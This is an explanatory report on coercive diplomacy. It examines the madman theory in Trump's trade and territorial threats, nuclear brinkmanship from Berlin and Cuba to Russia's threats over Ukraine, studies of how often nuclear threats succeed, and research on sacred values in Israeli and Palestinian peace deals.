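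Joshua Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) reports five survey experiments in which seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign opponents but significantly reduced his support at home. Leaders who need public support may find the strategy hard to keep up, as Nixon did when he worried about antiwar protests. But survey respondents do not risk a war if they answer wrongly, so their responses may not match what a government would do.

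*The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) gives three reasons why acting mad usually fails. Opponents may not understand the signal, may not believe it, or may believe it so completely that they no longer trust the leader to stop. Correcting one of these problems can make another worse. Nixon kept his alert discreet to limit the danger, which also made the message easier to miss. A more obvious display might have frightened opponents so much that they no longer trusted his promises.

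The advantage abroad that Schwartz found and the poor results that McManus found do not necessarily conflict. A survey can isolate the effect of a single threat, while a real leader's reputation also affects who challenges him. A leader thought to be mad might win slightly more from each crisis and still do worse overall because he faces more of them.

### Donald Trump's threats

Trump has openly embraced unpredictability. In 2016 he said he didn't want foreign governments "to know what I'm thinking". In October 2024, he told editors at the *Wall Street Journal* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would not blockade Taiwan because Xi respected him and knew he was crazy.

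Trump also tried the strategy directly in his first term. Axios reported in 2017 that he told his trade negotiator to warn South Korea that Trump was crazy enough to leave the two countries' trade agreement at any moment. In 2018 South Korea agreed to let the United States keep its tariff on pickup trucks for another 20 years and to admit more American cars that did not meet Korean safety standards. These concessions were real but small, because South Korean companies were not exporting pickup trucks to the United States and no American carmaker had reached the old limit on such cars.

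His second term provides more cases, with larger threats.

| Dispute | Demand | Threat | What the other side conceded | What Trump withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, April–May 2025 | Better trade terms | Tariffs that reached 145% | A cut in its retaliatory tariffs to 10% | Most of the new tariffs, leaving 30% |
| Canada, June 2025 | An end to its tax on digital services | New tariffs and no more trade talks | The tax | The refusal to talk |
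| European Union, July 2025 | Better trade terms | A 30% tariff | Acceptance of a 15% tariff and an end to its own tariffs on American industrial goods | Half of the threatened tariff |
| Greenland, January 2026 | The sale of Greenland to the United States | Tariffs on eight European countries | Talks about Arctic security | The tariffs |
| Iran, April 2026 | The reopening of the Strait of Hormuz | The destruction of power plants and bridges | Passage for ships during a two-week ceasefire | The attack, for the same two weeks |

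The Canadian case is the clearest success. Canada announced that it would drop the tax two days after Trump broke off the talks and hours before the first payments were due. But Trump's implied promise to ease off if Canada gave in proved weak. The talks resumed but produced no trade agreement by his deadline, and on 1 August he raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

The European Union also gave up more than it received. It had prepared tariffs of its own but did not impose them, and it accepted a much higher rate than its exporters had faced before Trump took office. It feared a trade war and depended on the United States for its defence, especially while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

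China retaliated instead, with tariffs of up to 125% and restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers could not easily replace. Both sides then backed down. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff in October 2025 after China tightened the restrictions. He dropped the threat when Xi agreed to suspend the new rules for a year. In both rounds, China's concessions were mostly reversals of its own recent measures.

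Defenders of this approach could also point to NATO. Trump had often suggested that the United States might not protect members that spent too little on defence. In June 2025 the allies agreed to a target of spending 5% of their national income on defence and related security by 2035, up from 2% for defence alone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already pushed many of them to spend more, but Trump's threats probably contributed too.

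Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described Trump's tariff threats as a way to create "strategic uncertainty" and gain leverage in negotiations. Critics argued that Trump's opponents could learn to wait for him to back down. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined the phrase "Trump always chickens out" for Trump's habit of announcing large tariffs and withdrawing them when markets fell. By this account, Trump seemed unpredictable at first, but each retreat made him easier to predict.

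### Greenland and Iran

The Greenland dispute gives the critics more support. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced tariffs of 10% on eight European countries from 1 February, rising to 25% in June, to last until Denmark agreed to sell the island. Four days later he ruled out using force. He then met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, dropped the tariffs and announced the "framework of a future deal". Denmark and Greenland continued to refuse any transfer of sovereignty.

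His defenders could reply that the demand for the whole island was an extreme opening offer and his real aim was more influence over Arctic security. He did get European governments to take the subject more seriously. However, a 1951 agreement already gave the United States broad rights to keep troops and build bases in Greenland, and Denmark had said it was willing to discuss expanding the American presence, so he could probably have got much of this by asking.

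Denmark also had reason to fear that a concession would invite more demands. Trump had spoken repeatedly of making Canada the 51st state, so his territorial ambitions did not seem limited to one place. McManus's theory predicts resistance in such a case.

Iran shows what can happen when a threat fails. In early 2026, Trump demanded new limits on Iran's nuclear programme and sent more forces to the region. Iran kept negotiating but would not accept his terms, including those on enriching uranium. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked targets across the region and halted most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised oil prices around the world.

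On 7 April, Trump made his most extreme threat, warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the strait. That evening the two sides accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had helped to arrange. On its face, this fits the madman theory, since Iran had refused for weeks and then agreed within hours of the threat.

But other things had changed besides the threat. Iran had suffered more than five weeks of bombing, Pakistan was offering both sides a way out, and Trump needed to end the disruption to oil supplies. Ships had used the strait freely before the war, so reopening it would have restored access that the war had cut off. The first talks after the ceasefire, in Islamabad, ended without an agreement on the nuclear dispute that had led to the war.

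Iran also had unusually good reasons to distrust American promises. In June 2025, Israel attacked it two days before planned nuclear talks with the United States, and American bombers joined in nine days later. The attack in February 2026 came days after another round of talks. An Iranian leader could easily believe that Trump would attack if Iran refused his terms, and still doubt that accepting them would keep the country safe.

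### Was it madness or power?

Trump won some concessions and retreated from some threats, but it is impossible to tell from his record how much he gained by seeming mad. The United States has the world's largest economy and its most powerful armed forces, so a calm, predictable president could also have won concessions by threatening tariffs. Trump succeeded mainly against allies that relied on American trade or protection. China, which could do serious harm in return, gave up much less. This suggests that the other side's alternatives mattered more than its opinion of his sanity.

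His threats also worked best when he asked for something limited that the other side could do without, such as Canada's digital tax. Ellsberg's arithmetic and McManus's theory would both predict this, but a threat from a leader thought to be sane would also work better when the demand is small.

Some of the harm may come later, as other countries try to depend less on the United States. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to let in a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products. Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada completed a trade deal with China.

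## Did nuclear brinkmanship win concessions?

Under the madman theory, a leader makes a ruinous threat believable by seeming willing to carry it out. Brinkmanship means raising the shared risk of a disaster that neither side wants, so that the other side backs down first. Even leaders whom everybody considers sane can use it.

### How can a sane leader threaten a war he doesn't want?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called brinkmanship "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later explained it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, because both would drown. But if he rocks the boat, it may tip over even if he never decides to capsize it, and the other person can end the danger by rowing.

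Governments deliberately raise the risk of war by putting forces on alert, stopping ships at sea or moving troops to places where they might clash. Each step increases the chance that a nervous officer or a false radar signal will start a war. The leader has to be willing to run that risk, which his opponent will find much easier to believe than a threat to order a war. The risk must also be partly beyond the leader's control, because if he could be sure of preventing an accident, his opponent could be sure of it too.

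Some invented numbers show who should win such a contest. Suppose a city is worth 50 units to one government and 20 to another, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. A government that stands firm gets the city if its opponent yields, and suffers the war if something goes wrong. The highest total risk of war it should accept is:

value of the city / (value of the city + cost of war)

This gives 4.8% for the first government and 2% for the second. If the risk rises gradually, the second should give up when the risk reaches 2%, and the first wins without choosing to fight.

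The 2% chance of war reduces the winner's expected gain from 50 units to about 29. The loser runs the same risk and gains nothing, so it has an expected loss of about 20 units and would have done better to yield at the start. It holds out because it doesn't know the winner's limit and hopes that limit is below 2%.

A larger arsenal could change the result by destroying more of the enemy's weapons before the enemy uses them. If the second government would lose only 400 units in a war, its limit would rise to 4.8%, the same as that of a rival that cares far more about the city. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear superiority has ever made that much difference.

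### Berlin, 1958–1961

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France kept troops in West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. Many East Germans escaped to the West through the city. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the three governments six months to agree to withdraw their troops and make West Berlin a "free city". If they did not, he threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and let it control the routes into the city.

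Western governments would then have had to accept East German control or force their way through. They had roughly 11,000 troops in West Berlin, surrounded by a far larger Soviet army, so they could not have won a local battle. A clash on the motorway could have led to a wider war, and nobody knew how far it would escalate.

The deadline passed in May 1959 while foreign ministers were discussing Germany in Geneva. Khrushchev formally dropped it that September, when he visited Eisenhower and secured a promise of further talks. A summit in Paris collapsed the following May, after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane.

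In June 1961 Khrushchev tried again with the new president, John F. Kennedy, and set a year-end deadline. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on how nuclear powers use conventional forces against each other, quotes Khrushchev's warning to the American establishment figure John McCloy. Khrushchev said he would answer each American division sent to Germany with two of his own, and would send 150 to 200 if necessary. Kennedy asked Congress for about $3.2 billion in extra defence spending and said the United States would fight to stay in West Berlin.

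In the early hours of 13 August, East German forces sealed the border around West Berlin and began to build the Wall. About 30,000 people had fled East Germany in July. The Western governments protested but did not try to stop the work, and Kennedy said privately that a wall was much better than a war. In October Khrushchev dropped his second deadline. Later that month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point for about 16 hours, until the two leaders agreed through a private channel to pull them back.

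Khrushchev did not get what he demanded. Western troops stayed, and he never signed the treaty. Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a January 2024 draft, that he undermined his own threats. The Soviet Union carried out more than 20 nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958 and almost 50 in the autumn of 1961, but he kept extending deadlines, softening demands and offering concessions. American officials concluded that he was unlikely to risk war.

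East Germany built the Berlin Wall on land it already controlled, without needing a Western concession, so Khrushchev might have been able to have it in 1958 without threatening anyone. His defenders could argue that the Wall solved his most urgent problem, the loss of East German workers. After three years of threats, Western leaders may have been relieved to accept a wall that left their own rights in West Berlin alone.

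### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect its communist government from an American invasion and to reduce the American lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He also prepared to bomb the sites and invade Cuba.

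Both militaries soon did dangerous things that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The US navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

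A flaw in brinkmanship is that it can create risks leaders don't know about, and those risks can't put pressure on them. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew how close the submarine's captain might have come to firing, so this risk made the crisis more dangerous without giving either side leverage.

According to Downes and Glaser, Khrushchev decided on 25 October to withdraw the missiles because he believed that an American invasion was coming and would lead to nuclear war. News that American nuclear forces had moved to DEFCON 2, their second-highest level of alert, had not yet reached Moscow. When it did, he wrote to Kennedy asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, his fear of an invasion eased, and he sent a second letter that also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

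Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. He also warned that little time was left. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the United States had removed the 15 Jupiters from Turkey by the end of April 1963.

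### What the secret promise hid

Only a handful of American officials knew about the promise, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. In December 1962 a magazine article based on official sources accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had suggested trading bases for the Soviet missiles. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, mentioned the Jupiters but denied there had been a bargain. Its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that Kennedy's diary was explicit about the deal and that he had changed the passage for the book.

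For more than 20 years, most people therefore learned that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given in. Some historians think this encouraged Johnson's government to expect North Vietnam to yield to carefully increased pressure too. A leader who copied Kennedy's public behaviour would have copied the blockade and the threat of invasion but not the concession.

The concession may not have been necessary. Khrushchev had apparently decided to accept the public terms before he received the ambassador's report. But Kennedy was prepared to concede much more than his posture suggested. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had arranged for the United Nations to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey and Cuba if the private offer failed.

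The threats also helped produce the concession. Khrushchev had meant to keep the missiles in Cuba, and he offered to remove them only when he expected an invasion. Kennedy's firmness seems to have made a deal possible, while his private flexibility made it easier for Khrushchev to accept and reduced the risk that the talks would fail. Because the promise was secret, however, Khrushchev could not use it to defend himself at home. His colleagues removed him from power two years later, and the humiliation over Cuba was one of their complaints.

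### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

Two crises are too few to show whether nuclear weapons usually help. In *Standoffs*, the largest comparison, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. Nuclear states facing an opponent without nuclear weapons did even worse, at 16%. After adjusting for other factors, including conventional military strength and the importance of the dispute, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29% probability of success for a nuclear state and 41% for a similar state without nuclear weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result also held when the researchers counted partial compliance as success and allowed some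 use of force.

They suggest three reasons why the weapons add so little. Most demands concern territory, prisoners or policies, and a nuclear bomb cannot capture a province without destroying it or free hostages without killing them. A government that used one would face sanctions and isolation, and would encourage other countries to build their own. The issue in dispute is also seldom important enough to the threatening state to justify those consequences.

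Brinkmanship could in theory make nuclear threats more credible, because the threatening state only has to risk a nuclear war, rather than deliberately start one. But Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders dislike giving up control, and they found little sign that nuclear weapons made leaders bolder. Nuclear states displayed or mobilised their forces in 78% of their threats, compared with 74% for other states.

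These results are much more informative about the effect of having nuclear weapons than about the effect of threatening to use them. Downes and Glaser found that only six of the 50 pairs of states with a nuclear-armed threatener involved any kind of nuclear threat. The 1979 hostage crisis in Tehran counts as a failure for a nuclear state, although nobody in Washington suggested a nuclear attack to free the American hostages. It is a fair test of whether nuclear weapons frighten opponents even when nobody mentions them, but not of the effect of mentioning them.

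Success rates can also mislead because they don't account for the size of the demands. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley pointed out that a state with a stronger position will probably ask for more. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons demands villages and gets them 32% of the time. Once it has nuclear weapons, it demands provinces and gets them 20% of the time. If a province is worth more than 1.6 times as much as a village, the country gains more on average despite its lower success rate. An ambitious opening offer can have the same effect, winning better terms but fewer deals.

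Beardsley added that nuclear states may differ from others in ways that the statistics don't measure. Countries in dangerous regions, or with ambitious foreign policies, have more reason to build nuclear weapons. These states might have had even less success without the weapons.

### Why did another study favour nuclear superiority?

Matthew Kroenig reached a very different conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann in a study published alongside their article in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* (CNAS, 2014). Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. According to a summary of this research for the Stanton Foundation, the link remained after allowing for conventional forces and for how states enter crises, while the importance of the issue to each side did not predict the result.

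Kroenig's explanation uses the same logic as the arithmetic above. A state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war than its opponent, so it can accept a higher risk of one, even if it isn't willing to start one deliberately.

The two studies differ partly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a case | What counts as success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | A demand backed by a threat of force, with or without nuclear weapons (210 threats) | The target meets every demand without the use of force | Nuclear states succeed 20% of the time, others 32% |
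| Kroenig | An international crisis between nuclear states (52 pairs in 20 crises), whether or not there was a threat | Winning the crisis | The side with more nuclear weapons wins more often |
| Downes and Glaser | A demand backed by an open or implied nuclear threat (10 threats) | The threat contributes to the target's compliance | 3 of 10 threats succeed |

Kroenig took his cases from a general database of international crises. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85% of these crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian soldiers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database records this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had denounced the rescue. But the United States did not threaten the Soviet Union, which conceded nothing.

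A weakness of Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition is that it ignores what the threatening state gives in return. The Cuban missile crisis counts as an American success even though Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Beardsley noted that a researcher could instead treat the Soviet Union as the challenger. It put missiles in Cuba and obtained the removal of the Jupiters and some safety for its ally.

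In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) accuse supporters of nuclear superiority of leaving out such concessions by the stronger side. They also argue that leaders who faced a nuclear crisis found superiority irrelevant or dangerous. This fits Kennedy, who had a much larger arsenal but feared that even a few Soviet missiles would cause unbearable losses. It fits Khrushchev less well, because he had the smaller arsenal and expected a war to end in defeat. Superiority could therefore put pressure on the weaker side even when the stronger side did not feel safe.

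### What happens when states can see the crisis coming?

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected a selection effect. Before a government defies a nuclear power, it considers how strong its opponent is and how much each side cares about the issue. If it expects to lose, it can give way early or avoid the dispute. The states still in a dispute when one makes a nuclear threat are therefore fairly evenly matched, and their weapons no longer predict who will win.

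Counting only the disputes that reach a nuclear threat can hide a state's real power. In an invented example, a strong state has disputes with ten weaker ones. Eight see that they would lose and give way at once. The other two care enough to resist until the strong state threatens each of them with nuclear weapons, and then one yields. A researcher who counted nuclear threats would find a success rate of 50%, although the strong state got its way in nine of the ten disputes.

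Downes and Glaser doubt that many governments have surrendered silently to avoid a nuclear threat. Concessions that large would be easy to notice, and they know of no examples. A target has little reason to yield early if it can wait to see whether the threat comes. They rely more on the argument that states enter these crises already knowing each other's strength, so only new information can decide the result. A government can provide that information by taking steps that would be too dangerous if the issue did not matter to it.

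A nuclear threat should have more effect when it comes as a surprise, because the target has not already taken the weapons into account. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until August 1945. Khrushchev knew about American nuclear weapons, but thought he could finish installing his missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed.

The January 2024 draft lists every nuclear threat that Downes and Glaser consider compellent.

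| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Could the target have expected it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | No | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdrawal from the Suez Canal | No | They withdrew, mainly because of American economic pressure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Withdrawal from West Berlin | Yes | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Withdrawal from West Berlin | Yes | Failure |
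| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Removal of missiles from Cuba | Partly | Success, with concessions by both sides |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | New border talks | Yes | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | New border talks | Yes | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | An end to the Vietnam War | Yes | Failure of Nixon's unclear alert |
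| 1973 | United States, Egypt | An end to its request for American and Soviet troops | No | Egypt dropped the request, probably for other reasons |
| 2001–2002 | India, Pakistan | An end to support for terrorist groups | Yes | Failure after minor concessions |

The draft's 30% success rate comes from three successes out of ten, and the abstract of the published article does not repeat it. The figure is too uncertain to rely on, because even if these were ten independent trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

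All three successes are also open to dispute. The Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and historians still argue about which event mattered more to Japan's surrender. The Cuban missile crisis ended in an exchange of concessions. In the third case, China agreed to meet with the Soviet Union but conceded very little else.

That dispute began in March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a border island and killed about 30 soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted new talks on the border. In June its bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, but the exercises achieved nothing. In August its diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. When the head of the CIA leaked these inquiries to reporters, China began evacuating people and factories from its cities, and in October it agreed to negotiate.

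Downes and Glaser think the second threat brought China to the talks because it convinced Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union cared about the border. Soviet nuclear superiority had been just as great in March, when it failed to prevent the ambush. But the threat may have done little to improve the terms for the Soviet Union, which made most of the concessions in the talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore call the result feeble at best.

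The list gives some support to the distinction between expected and unexpected threats. If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats worked, compared with one of the other six. These numbers are too small to prove anything, and Downes and Glaser already knew the results when they had to judge which threats were surprises. In the Suez case, a surprise threat failed because the Soviet Union lacked the missiles to carry it out.

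### Do bullies do worse than states that reciprocate?

If military power does not settle these contests, the way governments bargain may matter more. In 1979, Russell Leng and Hugh Wheeler compared the strategies states used in 20 twentieth-century disputes. Bullying states met any resistance with harsher threats and punishments, while reciprocating states answered threats with threats and concessions with concessions, sometimes offering a small concession first.

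Bullying tended to lead to war unless the other side tried to appease the bully. Reciprocating gave a state the best chance of avoiding both war and diplomatic defeat, even against a bully. Leng reached a similar conclusion in *Interstate Crisis Behavior* (1993), which covered 40 crises between 1816 and 1980.

He also found that a victory could make the next crisis worse. In a 1983 study, he followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three crises each. States that had lost one crisis usually tried more coercion in the next, apparently because they thought they had not been tough enough. A success rate that treats each crisis separately would leave out this effect.

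In *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988), Paul Huth studied 58 attempts between 1885 and 1984 to stop a state from attacking an ally or another country under the defender's protection. Roughly six in ten succeeded. Defenders did better with what he called a firm-but-flexible policy, in which they refused to give in to threats but offered to compromise if the other side would also give something up. They did less well when they refused all compromise or made concessions under pressure. Matching the opponent's military moves also worked better than exceeding them or holding back.

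Kennedy came close to this policy over Cuba, if his secret promise is included. He insisted that the missiles be removed but gave Khrushchev something in return. This fits the laboratory finding that soft bargainers do best by matching concessions.

Leng's and Huth's results are still correlations. A government that has already decided on war has no reason to compromise, so it may bully its opponent without the bullying causing the war. A government that sees room for a deal is more likely to be flexible. Huth's defenders were also trying to preserve the status quo, which is usually easier than forcing an opponent to give something up, so his findings may apply more to resisting a hardliner than to taking a hard line.

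### What did Russia's threats over Ukraine achieve?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought nuclear threats back to Europe. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes implicit nuclear threats as one way Russia tried to coerce Ukraine and deter the West.

The number of nuclear threats depends on how a threat is defined. Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, counted 135 between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, considers only one of them serious. A researcher could therefore add 135 mostly unsuccessful threats to a dataset, or just one.

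Perkovich calls most of the others allusions, meaning reminders of Russia's weapons with no indication of when or why it would use them. Some came with gestures, visible military actions such as a televised missile exercise. He takes a threat more seriously if it comes from the leader who can order an attack, includes a clear demand and follows heavy losses that call for immediate action. He also looks for rare physical preparations that involve nuclear weapons and make more sense as the start of an attack than as protection for the weapons.

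Secret preparations are more alarming in this scheme because a government that really intends to attack will try to hide them, so a display that everyone can see may look like a bluff. But a threat has no effect until the other side sees it, and a display that is too discreet may also look like a bluff. Downes and Glaser think Nixon's alert did because he had to keep it small enough to hide from the American public.

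The serious threat came in September 2022, while Ukrainian forces were driving back the Russian army. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said he would use all available weapons if Russian territory was in danger and added, "This is not a bluff". American intelligence agencies intercepted Russian military communications and told President Joe Biden that there was up to a 50% chance of a nuclear attack if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt.

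Putin presented this as a deterrent threat. But at the end of the month, he declared that four partly occupied Ukrainian regions were now Russian territory. He was in effect demanding a major concession from Ukraine, that it stop trying to recover its own land. Ukraine continued its advance, and in November Russian troops left Kherson, the capital of one of those regions. Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

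This looks like a failure of compellence, although the conditions in the American warning never arose. Russian lines did not collapse completely, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea. Putin had also reduced the pressure in late October by saying Russia did not need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Western governments had warned him of severe consequences, and in November leaders of the G20 group of large economies declared nuclear threats "inadmissible".

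Russia may have had more success in deterring the West. NATO countries did not send troops to fight, and they took months or years to supply some of the tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles that Ukraine requested. Critics blame these delays on fear of Russia's nuclear weapons. But governments also worried about their own stocks and how long it would take to train Ukrainian crews. NATO would also have had good reason to avoid a war with Russia even if Putin had never mentioned his nuclear weapons.

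Perkovich does not try to judge how far the threats worked. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, points out that researchers can usually see whether a target has met a demand to change its behaviour. It is much harder to show why something did not happen, so Russia's clearest possible gain is the hardest to measure.

Russia's many empty warnings may have weakened its later ones, as Khrushchev's expired deadlines did over Berlin. Western countries eventually supplied most of the weapons that Russia had warned them not to send. Perkovich worries that people who hear every nuclear allusion described as a threat will stop paying attention and miss a real one. A government that ignored a real threat could end up in a nuclear war it would have made concessions to avoid.

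## How do people respond to offers on issues they hold sacred?

A threat or a payment can change someone's mind only if they are willing to weigh it against what they want. People refuse to do this for some things. Most parents would not sell a child at any price and would think badly of anyone who made an offer. In a negotiation, this kind of refusal can look just like a hardline posture, but a better offer may strengthen the refusal.

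### Taboo trade-offs

A sacred value is one whose holder refuses to trade it for money or other material goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defined it as a value that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. For example, Gandhi made salt sacred in his campaign against British rule in India.

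Suppose the seller of the house has buried her husband's ashes under an oak in the garden. If she accepts a lower price because the buyer will take her furniture, she makes a routine trade-off between two ordinary goods. If the buyer offers her $2,000 to let him cut down the oak, he proposes a taboo trade-off between a sacred value and money. If the oak were about to fall on a neighbour's nursery, she would face a tragic trade-off between two sacred values.

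Tetlock and colleagues found that people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and with moral cleansing, which means trying to reassure themselves that they were still good people. In one comparison, people who considered the buying and selling of human body parts were angrier than people who considered paying a house cleaner. They also judged anyone who would allow the trade more harshly and were more willing to cut off contact with that person.

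This outrage depends partly on how the offer is presented. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone reframes it as routine or tragic. The seller might reject $2,000 for the oak but listen to a buyer who explains that its roots are cracking his child's bedroom wall.

### How do researchers identify sacred values?

Most researchers identify sacred values by asking people directly. They often use a question from the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca about how people feel about giving something up. The answers range from "this definitely needs to happen" to a refusal "no matter how great the benefits are". Researchers classify anyone who picks the last answer as holding a sacred value.

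People may call a value priceless but still be willing to sell it, so *The price of your soul* added an auction in which participants could earn up to $100 by signing a statement that contradicted one of their values. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) reports that people who had said they would not switch sides at any price were much less likely to sign for money. However, the signature was not binding, and someone who refused $100 might accept $100,000. The experimenters doubted that a higher limit would have mattered much, because few people asked for sums near $100.

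Asking people whether they would give up a value for money may also overcount sacred values. Sheikh and colleagues gave 334 Americans pairs of opposing statements, ranging from belief in God to a preference for Macs or PCs. On average, people said no amount of money would make them switch on 22 of 31 pairs. Few people can have 22 values for which they would make serious sacrifices. Answers also shift with circumstances. In a second study, 56 people in the New York area claimed an average of 15.9 sacred values if they had just answered questions about their religious practice, and 13.5 if those questions came afterwards.

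### Peace deals in the West Bank and Gaza

The best-known experiments tested people with much more at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some ruled them out whatever the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about keeping all of the "Land of Israel". Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right to return to homes inside Israel, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

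Ginges and colleagues ran two experiments with each population, using hypothetical peace deals that would create a Palestinian state beside Israel. A random third of participants read the deal alone, a third read it with a material incentive added, and a third read it with a symbolic concession, which acknowledged their side's values but was designed to add no material benefit.

| Who answered | What their side would give up | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
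|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Refusal to recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
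| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
| Settlers | Refusal to recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, although none would return | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | The right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
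| Refugees | Refusal to recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, with refugees settling only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The researchers measured anger and disgust at the deal, and support for violent opposition to it. They also asked refugees whether they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

The material incentive reduced anger and support for violence among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists in all three populations. Symbolic concessions lowered absolutists' anger or disgust in all three populations, and lowered support for violence among refugees. The fall in settlers' average support for violence was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers did not report one for students.

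Adding a symbolic concession to the deal roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. If 20% of a group would have reacted intensely to the deal without the concession, halving the odds lowers that to about 11%, and cutting them by three quarters lowers it to about 6%.

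These are changes in hostility, not acceptance, so a settler who is less furious about a deal may still vote against it. But leaders find it easier to sign an agreement that fewer people will fight, and Ginges and colleagues point out that a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election.

### Why would a payment make a deal worse?

Ginges and colleagues think that absolutists follow a moral rule against putting a material price on a sacred value. Asking them to give up Jerusalem already offends them, and offering payment for it draws attention to the price.

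Another possibility is that the payments were insultingly small. A billion dollars a year came to roughly $250 for each Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a promise of peace and prosperity, which is not a small offer, also backfired. But the researchers never offered the same people different amounts, so the experiments do not show whether a larger payment would cause more anger or eventually win people over.

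Participants might also have reacted to what an offer implied about the other side. An apology, for example, could suggest that Israel was serious about keeping its word. But symbolic concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

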